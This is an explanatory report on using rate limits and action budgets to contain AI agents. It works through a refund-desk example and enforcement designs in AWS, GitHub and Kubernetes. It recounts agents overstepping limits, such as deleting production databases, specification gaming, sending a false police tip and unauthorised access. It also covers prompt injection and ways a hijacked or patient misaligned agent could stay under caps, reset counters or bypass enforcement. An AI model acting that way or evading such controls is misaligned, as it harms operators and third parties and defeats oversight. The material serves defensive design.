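# Rate Limits and Action Budgets as a Safeguard Against Misbehaving AI Agents

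## What caps on agents limit, and against what

Rate limits and action budgets are numerical limits, or caps, on how much an AI agent may do, such as how many refunds it may issue in an hour, how much it may spend on a task, or how many bytes it may send out of a company's network. Banks capped withdrawals and websites capped requests from a single visitor long before AI agents existed, and operators now cap agents for much the same reason. An agent can act thousands of times before a person looks, and some of those actions may be mistaken or hostile. A cap limits how much the agent can do in total, without anyone having to work out which actions are bad.

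### Agents, actions and a refund desk

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, chooses a tool, executes the call and updates its state until it reaches its goal, refuses to continue or exhausts its budget.

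An action is one tool call that changes or discloses something outside the model. NIST's notice covers only agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. Disclosure is included here because it can leave every database unchanged. For example, an email containing a customer's address discloses the address without altering the company's files.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with tools to issue refunds of up to $200 each, send messages, and read customer records. On an ordinary day, the agent handles 400 conversations, issues 40 refunds worth $2,000 in all, and sends 1,200 short messages totaling about 600 kilobytes of text. The shop keeps 100,000 customer records of roughly 2 kilobytes each.

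This agent could issue false refunds, for example to accounts that a fraudster controls. At one $200 refund per second, it would pay out $720,000 in an hour. It could also send customer records to an outsider without authorisation, which security engineers call exfiltration. The shop can sometimes recover a refund, but it can't undo a leak once a stranger has read the records. Dollars also measure the damage from false refunds fairly well, while bytes are a poor measure of the damage from a leak, because the new address of someone hiding from a violent ex-partner takes up no more space than any other address.

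### What a cap can count

The shop could set four sorts of limit on its agent.

| Limit | What it counts | A setting for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Actions per unit of time | 10 refunds an hour |
| Volume | Number of actions in a task or period | 60 refunds a day |
| Value | Money that the actions move or cost | $3,000 of refunds a day |
| Data | Bytes or records that leave | 1 megabyte of outgoing text a day |

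A rate limit restricts actions or bytes per unit of time. An action budget restricts the total number, cost or value of actions in a task or a period. The two overlap, since a budget that renews every midnight is a slow rate limit. Operators also cap other quantities. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, puts budgets on tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), time, and the risk of making a change that breaks policy. It describes a budget as a mechanical point at which the agent must stop, escalate or roll back.

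The $200 ceiling on a single refund does not limit the day's total loss, because many small refunds can add up to a large one. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) addresses this problem for customer-facing agents. Each action a has a value v(a), such as the size of a refund. The agent may carry out the action alone only if v(a) ≤ κ, and anything larger goes to a human approver. The sum of v(a) over all actions in the last Δ hours must also not exceed K. For the shop, κ is $200, Δ is 24 hours and K is $3,000, so fifteen $200 refunds reach the limit. If the total exceeds K, the agent may not act alone again until someone has reviewed what happened.

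These caps work only if some component, called the enforcement point, counts the agent's actions and refuses those over the limit. The enforcement point must be outside the agent's reach. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change live systems. The agent had received and acknowledged the instruction, but nothing between it and the database enforced the freeze. A prompt that tells an agent to issue no more than 60 refunds a day is likewise a request rather than a cap.

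### Malfunctioning, compromised and misaligned agents

A malfunctioning agent tries to do its operator's task but fails through error. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. A financial-services company was using an agent to reconcile its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, the formatting tool it called for that record failed, and it got stuck in a loop trying to correct the error. Without any attacker involved, the agent made more than 15,000 paid calls to other services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

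A looping agent quickly reaches a cap on calls. This one made at least 250 calls a minute at a little over $3 each, so a cap of 200 calls would have stopped it within the first minute and kept the bill under $700. The cap might not have protected the live transactions, since 200 calls leave room for some bad writes to a billing database. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running many coding agents side by side, reports a smaller case in which a runaway agent spent about $15 before anyone noticed. It recommends a warning at 80% of the limit, slower service at 90% and a halt at 100%.

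Some malfunctions take only one action, though. The deletion of the production database was one, and *Bounded Loops* mentions another agent that erased an entire drive while trying to clear a project's cache. No limit above zero on the number of actions would have prevented either.

A compromised agent is one that an attacker steers through its inputs or the machine it runs on. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the shop, the instructions could arrive in a complaint about a late parcel.

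What such an agent does under a cap depends on the attacker's goal. Dehghantanha lists data exfiltration, fraud and "Denial of Cash", which means running up a victim's bills, among attackers' goals. A spending budget almost completely prevents Denial of Cash, because running up a bill requires volume. Fraud and exfiltration can be done in small amounts. A thief who has a shop's agent issue 500 refunds in a morning hits the limit at once, but if the thief has it issue five false $200 refunds a day on top of the $2,000 in legitimate ones, the enforcement point blocks none of them.

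A misaligned agent pursues aims that its operators did not intend, with no attacker involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a mild example from August 2026, in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The notice by ASD (2026) on the incident classifies this as specification gaming, meaning shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention. The assistant took very few actions, so any cap loose enough for ordinary bookings would have allowed them.

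The shop's equivalent might be an agent that refunds nearly everyone who complains because its developers reward it for high satisfaction scores. It will trip the value limit if its refunds are lavish enough, but not if it is only somewhat too generous. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* notes that trading controls do not evaluate intent, and that an agent that games its reward does so entirely within their bounds. A more capable misaligned agent that could plan around its limits would have the same reason as a patient thief to stay below them. The gym assistant is not evidence of such planning, because it took a short route to something its user had asked for.

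These three kinds do not match the official lists exactly. NIST distinguishes attacks that work through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that behave dangerously. Either of the first two can produce what this report calls a compromised agent. Plain malfunction has no separate entry, although it is the kind that caps handle best.

### Permissions, approvals and filters

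Caps work alongside three other controls that people easily confuse with them.

Permissions determine which actions an agent may take. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government standard, tells agencies to list the tools each agent requires and limit its access to those. The refund agent has permission to send messages but not to change prices. Permissions don't prevent harm when the harmful action is permitted. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff told a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it a credential for an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code. GitHub was an approved domain, and the assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account. A limit on outgoing data might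 have stopped the transfer, but perhaps not, because an assistant that manages code repositories also moves a lot of data in normal use.

Approval requires a person to decide on an individual action. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement in which rules forbid some actions outright and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. They identify its main weakness as approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start clicking "approve" by reflex.

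Checks that review actions one at a time can also miss the total risk, a weakness that more attentive reviewers would not fix. In the experiments of *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), local checks approved every action by a fleet of agents, yet the fleet overran its limit on irreversible risk by up to 48 times. A shared running total, updated before each action took effect, kept the fleet within the limit in every run where the amounts added were correct. Meeting that condition requires someone to quantify each action's irreversibility beforehand, and the paper leaves open how to do this.

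A content filter checks whether an action looks harmful, such as a message that looks like a leak or a refund that looks like fraud. It is the only one of these controls meant to recognise harm automatically, which is difficult. Dehghantanha assumes that attackers can get past filters, and concludes that operators must plan for the model to follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

The main attraction of a cap is that it works without having to recognise misbehaviour. The enforcement point adds a number to a total and compares the total with a limit, and clever wording cannot change the sum. The same counter applies whether the agent is looping, hijacked or working towards something its operators never intended, and the operators need not know which. It also applies however confident the model is. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* separates its action ceiling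 from controls that trigger on low confidence because an agent can misread an ambiguous request with full confidence, and the ceiling still limits the resulting damage.

A cap restricts honest work as well as misbehavior. On a day when a faulty product brings in 90 legitimate claims, the shop's limit of 60 refunds turns away 30 customers who are owed money. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds the same tradeoff in quotas on tokens, running time and calls to other services, which keep systems available but lower the quality of the output and need careful tuning. The usual advice is therefore to layer the controls. Huang and Zhou nest theirs, starting with isolation of the agent's process, files and network access and ending with rate limits and budget caps. They justify the nesting partly by pointing to actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

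### Harm that needs throughput

A simulation close to the shop's situation suggests that a cap may do little when it limits the wrong thing. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) put a refund agent through five customer-service scenarios, including a routine return, a refund request with a fraud flag and a request to delete an account. The simulator counted losses from wrongful refusals as well as wrongful refunds, so that blocking everything would not count as a success. With no restrictions, the mean loss was $302. A static cap reduced it by 5%, to $287. A tight risk budget, which allowed only safe record-keeping and small payments, reduced it to $13, but also released far less of the agent's authority (0.20 on a normalised scale, against 0.747 under the static cap). Five scripted scenarios are thin evidence about real refund desks, but the result is what one would expect when the costly mistakes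 are single decisions, such as paying one fraudulent claim or deleting one account, rather than a flood of actions that a cap could hold back.

An operator has to set a cap above the agent's busiest day of legitimate work, or the agent cannot do its job, and a misbehaving agent can still do any harm that fits under the cap. Caps should therefore help most against harm that needs much more throughput (actions, dollars or bytes in a given time) than legitimate work does. The operator can choose from a wide range of safe settings if the harm needs a hundred times the legitimate rate. But when the harm needs no more than that rate, any cap low enough to prevent it also stops the work.

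The shop's complete customer database is 200 megabytes, more than 300 times what its agent sends on a normal day. Under a limit of 1 megabyte a day, the agent would need at least 200 days to send it all out as plain text. The limit wouldn't stop the agent from leaking one customer's address, which fits in the first message. False refunds fall between these two cases. Honest refunds come to $2,000 a day and the limit is $3,000, so a patient thief could take $1,000 a day, compared with $720,000 an hour with no cap. That would still add up to $30,000 in a month if nobody checks the accounts.

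## How actions are counted and refused

A limit of 60 refunds a day can mean several things. The enforcement point could reset its count at midnight, count the refunds issued in the previous 24 hours, or refill the agent's allowance gradually. The choice determines how many refunds a hijacked agent can issue in a short burst, which matters if the shop's staff would notice the fraud within a few hours.

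### Windows, buckets and budgets

A fixed window is the simplest method. The enforcement point keeps one counter, adds one for each refund, refuses any refund that would push the counter above N, and resets the counter to zero at a set time. An agent can exploit the reset by issuing refunds just before and just after it. If N is 60 and the reset comes at midnight, the agent can issue 60 refunds at 11:59 p.m. and 60 more at 12:01 a.m., for a total of 2N in two minutes. It can't exceed 2N in any 24 hours, because that period overlaps at most two windows and each window allows at most N. The shop's $3,000 value limit would have the same flaw if it reset at midnight, and an agent could refund $6,000 in two minutes.

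A sliding window removes the flaw. When a request arrives, the enforcement point counts the refunds it has admitted in the last 24 hours and refuses the request if there are already N. No 24-hour period, whenever it begins, can then contain more than N refunds. This takes more memory because the enforcement point has to store the time of every recent action instead of a single total. *Authoring temporal policies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a working example from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service AWS sells for running agents. The rule blocks a money transfer if the agent has already requested three or more in the last five minutes.

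Under either window, an agent can use its whole allowance in one burst and then has to wait. A token bucket lets the operator set the burst size and the long-run rate separately. The bucket is a counter that holds at most b tokens and refills at a steady r tokens an hour. (These are not the text tokens of language models.) Each action removes one token, and the enforcement point refuses an action when less than one token is left.

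An agent can take at most b + rt actions in a period of length t, because each action removes one token and the count never goes below zero. The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start of the period, and at most rt more arrive during it.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a bucket that holds up to 20 tokens and gains one every six minutes. The bucket is full at 9:00.

| Time | Tokens available | Refunds requested | Admitted | Refused | Tokens left |
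|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 9:30 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10:30 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 13:00 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Between 10:30 and 13:00, 25 more tokens arrive. The bucket already has 6 and holds only 20, so 11 are discarded. The agent therefore issues 49 refunds over the four hours, 11 fewer than the formula's maximum of 20 + 10 × 4 = 60.

Over a full day the same bucket admits up to 260 refunds, more than four times the shop's daily limit. To guarantee no more than 60 refunds in any 24 hours, a bucket of 20 could regain room for only one refund every 36 minutes, which would be very slow on a busy afternoon. It's easier to run the bucket and a daily limit together and admit a refund only if it passes both. Operators should also check the defaults when they use a limiter built for web traffic. AWS sets the maximum bucket in API Gateway, its general product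 for managing web requests, at 5,000 requests per account and region, which would allow a burst of $1 million if each request were a $200 refund.

A fixed budget per task never refills, so the agent can take at most B actions, however long the task lasts. This works well for a coding job with a clear beginning and end, but less well for a service desk, where each conversation is a new task with its own budget. The shop's agent handles 400 conversations a day, so a budget of one refund per conversation would permit 400 refunds a day, worth up to $80,000. An attacker who can open conversations can also create more budgets. A per-task budget therefore also needs a limit on the number of tasks.

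### Charging before the action

The enforcement point can count an action against the budget when the agent requests it or when the tool reports that it has finished. Waiting until it finishes avoids counting actions that fail, but can let an agent exceed its budget by making several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) covers the language operators use to write AgentCore's history-based rules and gives an example from AWS. An agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time, because none has settled, and allows all three. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, so it reaches $4,000 after the second and denies the third.

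Under the faulty rule, a hundred simultaneous transfers would pass as easily as three. How far the agent exceeds the limit depends only on how many calls it can start before the first one finishes.

Even a rule that counts actions when they are requested can fail if the enforcement point checks the total and updates it in separate steps. If two refund requests arrive together, it might read a count of 59 for each, allow both, and record a total of 60 instead of 61. The enforcement point has to check and update the total in one indivisible operation.

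When the enforcement point deducts allowance before an action runs, an action that fails still uses up allowance. The enforcement point can restore it, but only after confirming that the action failed. A timeout is not enough confirmation, because a refund that times out may still have reached the customer's bank.

The number of tokens a language model call will use isn't known in advance, because it depends on how much the model writes. According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, AgentCore's gateway, the component that agents' calls pass through, estimates the length of the prompt before forwarding a call and records the true total after the response. AWS warns that usage can exceed the limit before the true totals are recorded. Under a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute, 50 simultaneous calls with 500-token prompts would all pass, but if each answer ran to 8,000 tokens, together they would use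 425,000. A stricter design reserves enough tokens for the longest possible answer and returns what the model didn't use. If that maximum were 8,000 tokens, it would admit only five of those calls at once, which keeps usage within the limit but leaves capacity idle when answers are shorter. The gateway can also limit how many calls are open at the same time, which reduces the excess without reserving tokens.

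A plain count treats a $1 refund and a $200 refund alike. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives a similar example for computing time, in which a request that finishes in 50 milliseconds and one that streams for 90 seconds each use one unit of a request limit. Weighting each action by the money or computing time it uses fixes this, so that a $200 refund removes 200 tokens from the bucket. The bound b + rt still holds, now in dollars. The bucket must be at least as large as the largest legitimate refund, or that refund can never go through. The enforcement point should also reject negative amounts, since an agent could otherwise submit them to lower its running total.

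Small differences in wording also change the limit here. AgentCore's example of a cumulative budget refuses any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so it allows only two transfers of 1,000. The shop intends to allow fifteen $200 refunds, but the same rule would allow only fourteen.

AgentCore's gateway checks rate limits before permissions, so a call the agent has no permission to make still counts against the limit. A compromised agent could exhaust a limit it shares with honest users by making forbidden calls, even if none succeeded. AWS recommends setting the rate for blocked callers to zero, so that they are turned away before they use any of the allowance.

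### Queue, deny, ask or halt

When an action exceeds the limit, the enforcement point can hold it in a queue until allowance becomes available. Legitimate actions still go through eventually, but so do harmful ones unless someone cancels them. If a thief has the agent request 500 false refunds at once, a bucket of 20 that refills at 10 an hour lets 20 through immediately and the other 480 over the next 48 hours. The shop has those two days to notice the fraud and cancel the remaining refunds, but honest customers have to wait behind the false claims in the meantime.

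Denial is simpler. The enforcement point discards the action and returns an error, usually HTTP status code 429 (Too Many Requests). The agent can try again later. Denial doesn't end an attack, because a compromised agent can still use its full allowance every day.

When an agent reaches a limit, the system can ask a person to approve the action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) describes how this could work for agents that manage servers. The gateway suspends the call and shows a reviewer its exact arguments, who requested it, and why. The approval expires and covers only that tool and those arguments, so an agent could not use approval for a $20 refund to issue one for $200. Reviewing only the actions above a limit also involves far fewer requests than reviewing everything, which should help with approval fatigue.

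A halt stops the agent until someone reviews what happened. If the shop's agent halts at its $3,000 limit, a thief gets at most $3,000 before a review, whereas daily denials would let the thief keep taking money each day. But anyone who can push the agent over its limit can then shut down the refund desk. Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker, a mechanism that halts the agent on signs of trouble other than volume: repeated failures to repair the same object, repeated refusals by the permission rules, or a change that doesn't improve the problem it was meant to fix. An agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database would trip the breaker after a few attempts, perhaps well before reaching any hourly limit.

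### Keeping the counter out of reach

Rate limits and action budgets fail if the agent can alter the count. Narasimha assumes that an attacker who successfully plants instructions controls every later choice of tool and argument. The attacker could then alter a counter kept inside the agent's own program or in a file that the agent can edit. Dehghantanha similarly treats the model as an untrusted source of code, and includes the layer that runs its tools and enforces resource limits among the components that the system's security depends on.

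A protected counter is useless if the agent can act without going through it. If the shop's agent held the password to the payment company's system, it could issue refunds there directly, and the enforcement point would not count them. The tool behind the enforcement point should therefore hold the password instead, and the network should block every other route. In Narasimha's design, separate tool servers hold the credentials, and the agent can reach only the gateway, the model it runs on and the service that looks up network addresses.

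The agent must also have no control over the identifier that the enforcement point uses to count its actions. AgentCore's history-based rules count actions within a session, and the caller supplies the session identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset the count by starting a new session, and advises against using such a rule as a hard limit on anyone who controls the identifier. If the agent's code generates the identifier, an attacker who takes over that code can reset the count at any time. The shop could fix this by having a separate program assign the agent one identifier for the whole day.

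Finally, the record of actions has to survive restarts and have accurate timestamps. According to InfoQ, AWS's requirements for anyone running Dogwood themselves include trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. A wrong clock could drop yesterday's refunds from a sliding window too early, and a counter held only in memory would reset to zero after a crash.

### Limits in GitHub, AgentCore and Kubernetes

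GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents in response to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report. Its enforcement is unusually strict in that the agent can only read. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, the agent submits any proposed change to a separate system that validates it, logs it and applies a maximum per run. The default maximum is one for assigning work to another agent or starting another workflow.

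GitHub chose that number to prevent exponential growth. If each agent could start three more, the tenth generation would contain 59,049 agents. With a maximum of one, each generation contains a single agent, but the chain could still continue indefinitely. Other limits address this: changes made by the system's own account do not trigger new workflows, the agent's step times out after 20 minutes by default, and an operator can set a time after which the workflow stops running. GitHub also imposes a ten-second delay between assignments to agents. Operators cannot switch it off, but it matters only if they have raised the maximum above one.

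An operator can also limit each user to between one and ten runs per window of up to three hours. GitHub cancels a run that exceeds the limit. By default, anyone with write access to the repository is exempt. The limit stops a stranger from repeatedly triggering the agent with comments, but it doesn't restrict a maintainer's stolen account unless the operator removes the exemption.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes permission rules that operate outside the agent's code. A gateway intercepts each tool call and allows or denies it under those rules. AWS added rate limits to the gateway on August 6, 2026, according to Kamino's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (2026). An operator can set separate limits for each caller, each tool, or each combination of the two, and a request must pass all of them.

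These limits suit computer traffic better than refunds because they count requests per second or per minute. Even the lowest whole-number setting above zero, one request a minute, permits 1,440 refunds a day, worth up to $288,000. To set a daily limit, the shop would need the history-based rules, which AWS's *Temporal policies* says can cover at most the past 24 hours. But changing one of these rules ends all active sessions, and new sessions begin with an empty history. If the agent had paid out $3,000 by noon and the shop then tightened the rule, the count would restart from zero.

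It's also easy to attach a limit to the wrong identity. When an agent calls a tool with its user's credentials, AgentCore counts the call against that user. When the agent obtains credentials of its own, limits that operators wrote for individual users no longer match its calls, and AWS tells operators to write a separate limit for the agent. (A limit that several agents share raises further problems of coordination.)

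AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* presents the gateway's limits as a ceiling that holds however an agent behaves. However, AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains that if the limiting service is unavailable, or the gateway cannot work out which limit applies, the request goes through. AWS tells operators "do not rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary". Letting requests through during a fault, or failing open, makes sense for a search tool, where an outage would annoy more people than a burst of extra searches. For refunds, the shop should prefer to fail closed and make customers wait, since an hour without limits could cost it $720,000. The history-based rules are stricter in this respect, because a request without a session identifier fails.

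Narasimha's October 2026 design is for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The design's gateway limits the rate of calls per agent, per tool and per session, and sets budgets for tool calls, changes, model tokens and money. It also limits changes per object, so an agent allowed to restart twenty programs once each could not restart one program twenty times. The shop could similarly limit refunds per customer account, in addition to a limit on total refunds.

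A second check inside Kubernetes rejects certain changes outright, such as deleting a running program, even if the agent has stolen a credential and bypassed the gateway. Narasimha also sets it to reject requests if the check stops working. However, it examines each request separately and keeps no count, so an agent that bypassed the gateway would escape the gateway's rate limits and budgets. Narasimha supports the design by reasoning through four attack scenarios, but reports no measurements of attacks stopped or delays caused, and gives no incident data for the claim that runaway loops are the most likely harm in practice.

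### A proven bound and an unenforced one

*Bounded Loops* tries to prove, before an agent starts work, how much it can spend. In its system, a worker agent attempts a task, a separate checker that the worker cannot edit decides whether the result passes, and a declared budget limits the attempts to m. The run stops after at most m attempts, provided each attempt ends. The proof is short because the attempt counter rises by one each time and nothing lowers it.

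The argument gets harder when several such loops feed into one another and a late failure can send work back to an earlier step. That step needs its attempts restored to redo the work, so a counter that only went up can now go back down. If each step also had its own repair allowance, two steps could send work back to each other forever without running out. The solution is a single number R that limits repair rounds for the entire run and never resets. The total is then at most (R + 1) × Σm, where Σm is the sum of the steps' attempt limits. Four steps with five attempts each and two repair rounds can make at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts, which the operator can calculate before authorising anything. The system reads the number of rounds used from a permanent log. When the researchers kept the number in memory instead, a restart reset it and their test run never finished.

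The theorem limits attempts, each of which can include many actions. If one attempt can include 50 tool calls, 60 attempts can include 3,000, so an operator who wants to limit refunds or emails still needs a cap on those. Another result limits time. The worker runs for at most W seconds in total, and the whole run lasts at most W + G, where G is the time allowed for the checker. The system never cuts a check short, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. In the released version G equals W, so a run with a ten-minute ceiling can last twenty minutes. W includes time reserved for the worker to write up what it has done, so a halt doesn't discard that work. If a person uses the kill switch, the agent stops immediately, with no write-up.

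A softer rule ends a run after w attempts in a row that change nothing. With w set to 3, a worker that makes two useful attempts and then gets stuck stops after five, even if its hard limit is ten. In tests with a scripted worker, the number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine cases for the hard limit and all four for the softer rule. These tests confirm that the controller counts correctly, but they can't show how real agents behave.

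The researchers then found that their own system did not enforce its time limits. All 69 task definitions in their catalogue declared one. The software validated the number, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards, but checked the elapsed time against it only at the start of each attempt. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

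Because the time limits were not enforced, no one had noticed that they were also too short for real agents. Of the 69 tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The demonstration worker took about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so every test passed. When the researchers timed 31 turns by real agents from four providers, the median was 48.3 seconds. Enforcing the original limits would have stopped every real run partway through its first attempt.

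The rule for stuck workers had failed too. Several versions of the software kept comparing the worker's files with a snapshot taken at the start of the run. After one early change, every later attempt looked productive, so the rule could not trigger.

An operator could have read every setting in this system and found nothing wrong. The researchers therefore delete the code that enforces each limit and check whether any test fails. When they removed the repaired time check, a task with a two-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds.

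## How much harm fits under a cap

Before an agent starts work, its operator can calculate the largest loss that an enforced cap allows. The calculation uses the cap's settings, the most harm that one action can do, and the response time, measured from the first harmful action until the agent has actually stopped. The operator chooses the settings but has to estimate the harm and the response time, and either estimate can be badly wrong.

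### A bound in dollars

Call the most harm that one action can do h, and the response time T. A token bucket that holds b tokens and refills at rate r admits at most b + rT actions before the agent stops. If every one of them did the most harm possible, the total would be

h × (b + rT).

The shop's bucket holds 20 tokens and gains 10 an hour, and its largest refund is $200. Suppose an attacker takes over the agent at 9:00 and a bookkeeper notices and shuts it down at 15:30, 6.5 hours later. By then the agent could have issued 85 refunds (20 + 10 × 6.5), worth up to $17,000. If nobody notices for 90 days, it could issue 21,620 refunds, worth up to about $4.3 million.

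| Response time | Most refunds | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 20 | $4,000 |
| 2 hours | 40 | $8,000 |
| 6.5 hours | 85 | $17,000 |
| 1 day | 260 | $52,000 |
| 90 days | 21,620 | $4,324,000 |

After two hours, the initial burst and the refill have contributed equally to the loss. If the shop can usually stop a bad agent sooner, it should make the bucket smaller. If stopping the agent takes longer, the refill rate matters more. After 90 days, a bucket of 10 instead of 20 would reduce the loss by only $2,000, whereas halving the refill rate would cut it roughly in half.

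An agent without a cap, issuing one $200 refund per second, would pay out the same $4.3 million in about six hours. With the bucket, this takes 90 days, which gives the shop far more time to notice. But the loss keeps growing by $2,000 an hour until someone stops the agent.

If the agent may be hijacked, h should be the largest refund it can issue, which at the shop is $200, because an attacker would ask for that amount every time. Using the average refund of $50, which puts the cost of 85 refunds at $4,250, might be reasonable for an agent that malfunctions at random. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) makes this point about agents that earn wider authority as they work. Against an adversary, authorising the highest level amounts to authorising everything beneath it, unless moving up depends on something the agent can't bring about itself. Suppose the shop starts its agent at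 $50 per refund and raises the limit to $200 after 100 refunds without a complaint. A hijacked agent could issue 100 legitimate refunds first, so h is still $200. If a manager has to approve the increase, h is $50 until the manager does.

### How long a bad agent keeps running

Response time includes noticing the harm, deciding to intervene, and carrying out the halt. Companies can make the halt fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system so that model output also stops if the system goes down.

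Those 35 seconds start with the order, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the harm. OpenAI has a separate target for that. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, its new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, using roughly 20% more computing. If the shop could match both times, its agent would issue at most 25 false refunds, worth $5,000, plus any issued while someone read the alert and decided what to do. The shop would have to build its own systems, though, since OpenAI's monitor OpenAI's own research and training. Halting a model's output also doesn't recall refunds that have already gone to the bank.

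It can take far longer than 30 minutes to notice that an agent has misbehaved. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

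The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this group of incidents as minimal. Nothing indicates that the model kept sending tips for 81 days. But if the shop took 81 days to notice false refunds, its bucket would let through 19,460 of them, worth about $3.9 million. Once the shop noticed, a halt that took 35 seconds instead of an hour would save about $2,000.

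At least one such delay was longer than 81 days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company found test records that an earlier search had missed. The records led it to an incident from January in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. The 90 days in the shop's example are therefore a realistic worst case, even for a company that studies its models closely.

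Noticing harm lowers the bound only if the agent is then stopped. Bouke (2026) models this in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* by counting a monitor as a control only if it can end the run. A monitor that only observes doesn't change the agent's chance of causing harm. The shop could cheaply limit T by having someone compare each evening's refunds with the goods customers returned, and giving that person the authority to stop the agent. If the comparison reliably caught false refunds, T would be about a day at most.

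### When one action is enough

The bound is useless if a single action can do unlimited harm, as when an agent deleted a production database during the code freeze of July 2025. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar case from April 2026. A coding agent doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) gives the same time. A system that needs 35 seconds to halt an agent would have been too slow even if someone had given the order the moment the deletion began. A rate limit on the agent's assigned tools might not have counted the deletion at all, because the agent reached the database with a key it had found itself.

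An enforcement point may count many changes as one action. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed a developer's work at that speed. A limit of 100 deleted files per task would have saved most of the files, but only if the enforcement point counted files. One command can delete a whole folder, and a limit on commands would count that as one action. Operators should count the objects an action changes wherever they can, not just the agent's calls. This doesn't help when the agent can delete a whole database as a single object.

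An action budget can still lower the *chance* of a one-action disaster, because an agent with fewer attempts has fewer opportunities to cause one. Bouke works out by how much. In this model, each attempt at a task ends in approved completion, a safe stop, an effect outside the agent's permitted scope, or another attempt. Let e be the chance that an attempt has an out-of-scope effect, and q the chance that it ends the run in any way. If both stay constant, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within n attempts is

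(e/q) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of deleting the database and a 19% chance of finishing the job or stopping safely, so the chance that an attempt ends the run, q, is 20%. The chance of a deletion is 1% with one attempt, 1.8% with two and 4.5% with ten, and it never rises above 5% however many attempts the operator allows. An operator willing to accept a 2% chance could allow two attempts. Cutting the budget from 100 attempts to ten would hardly help, because most runs end well before the tenth attempt.

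The budget matters much more when the task is impossible. Suppose the agent can't finish, and each attempt has a 1% chance of deleting the database and a 1% chance of ending in a safe stop. The chance of a deletion is 43% with a budget of 100 attempts and 9% with a budget of ten. A limit on retries is therefore most useful for an agent that keeps trying when it should give up.

These percentages are invented, and operators don't yet have real ones. Bouke examined 102 published safety evaluations of agents and found none that recorded everything needed to estimate the full model. The chances might also change with the budget. An agent that knows it has two attempts left could behave differently from one that has fifty, so an operator who measures the risk under one limit can't assume the formula will be right for another.

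### Harm that compounds and harm that lasts

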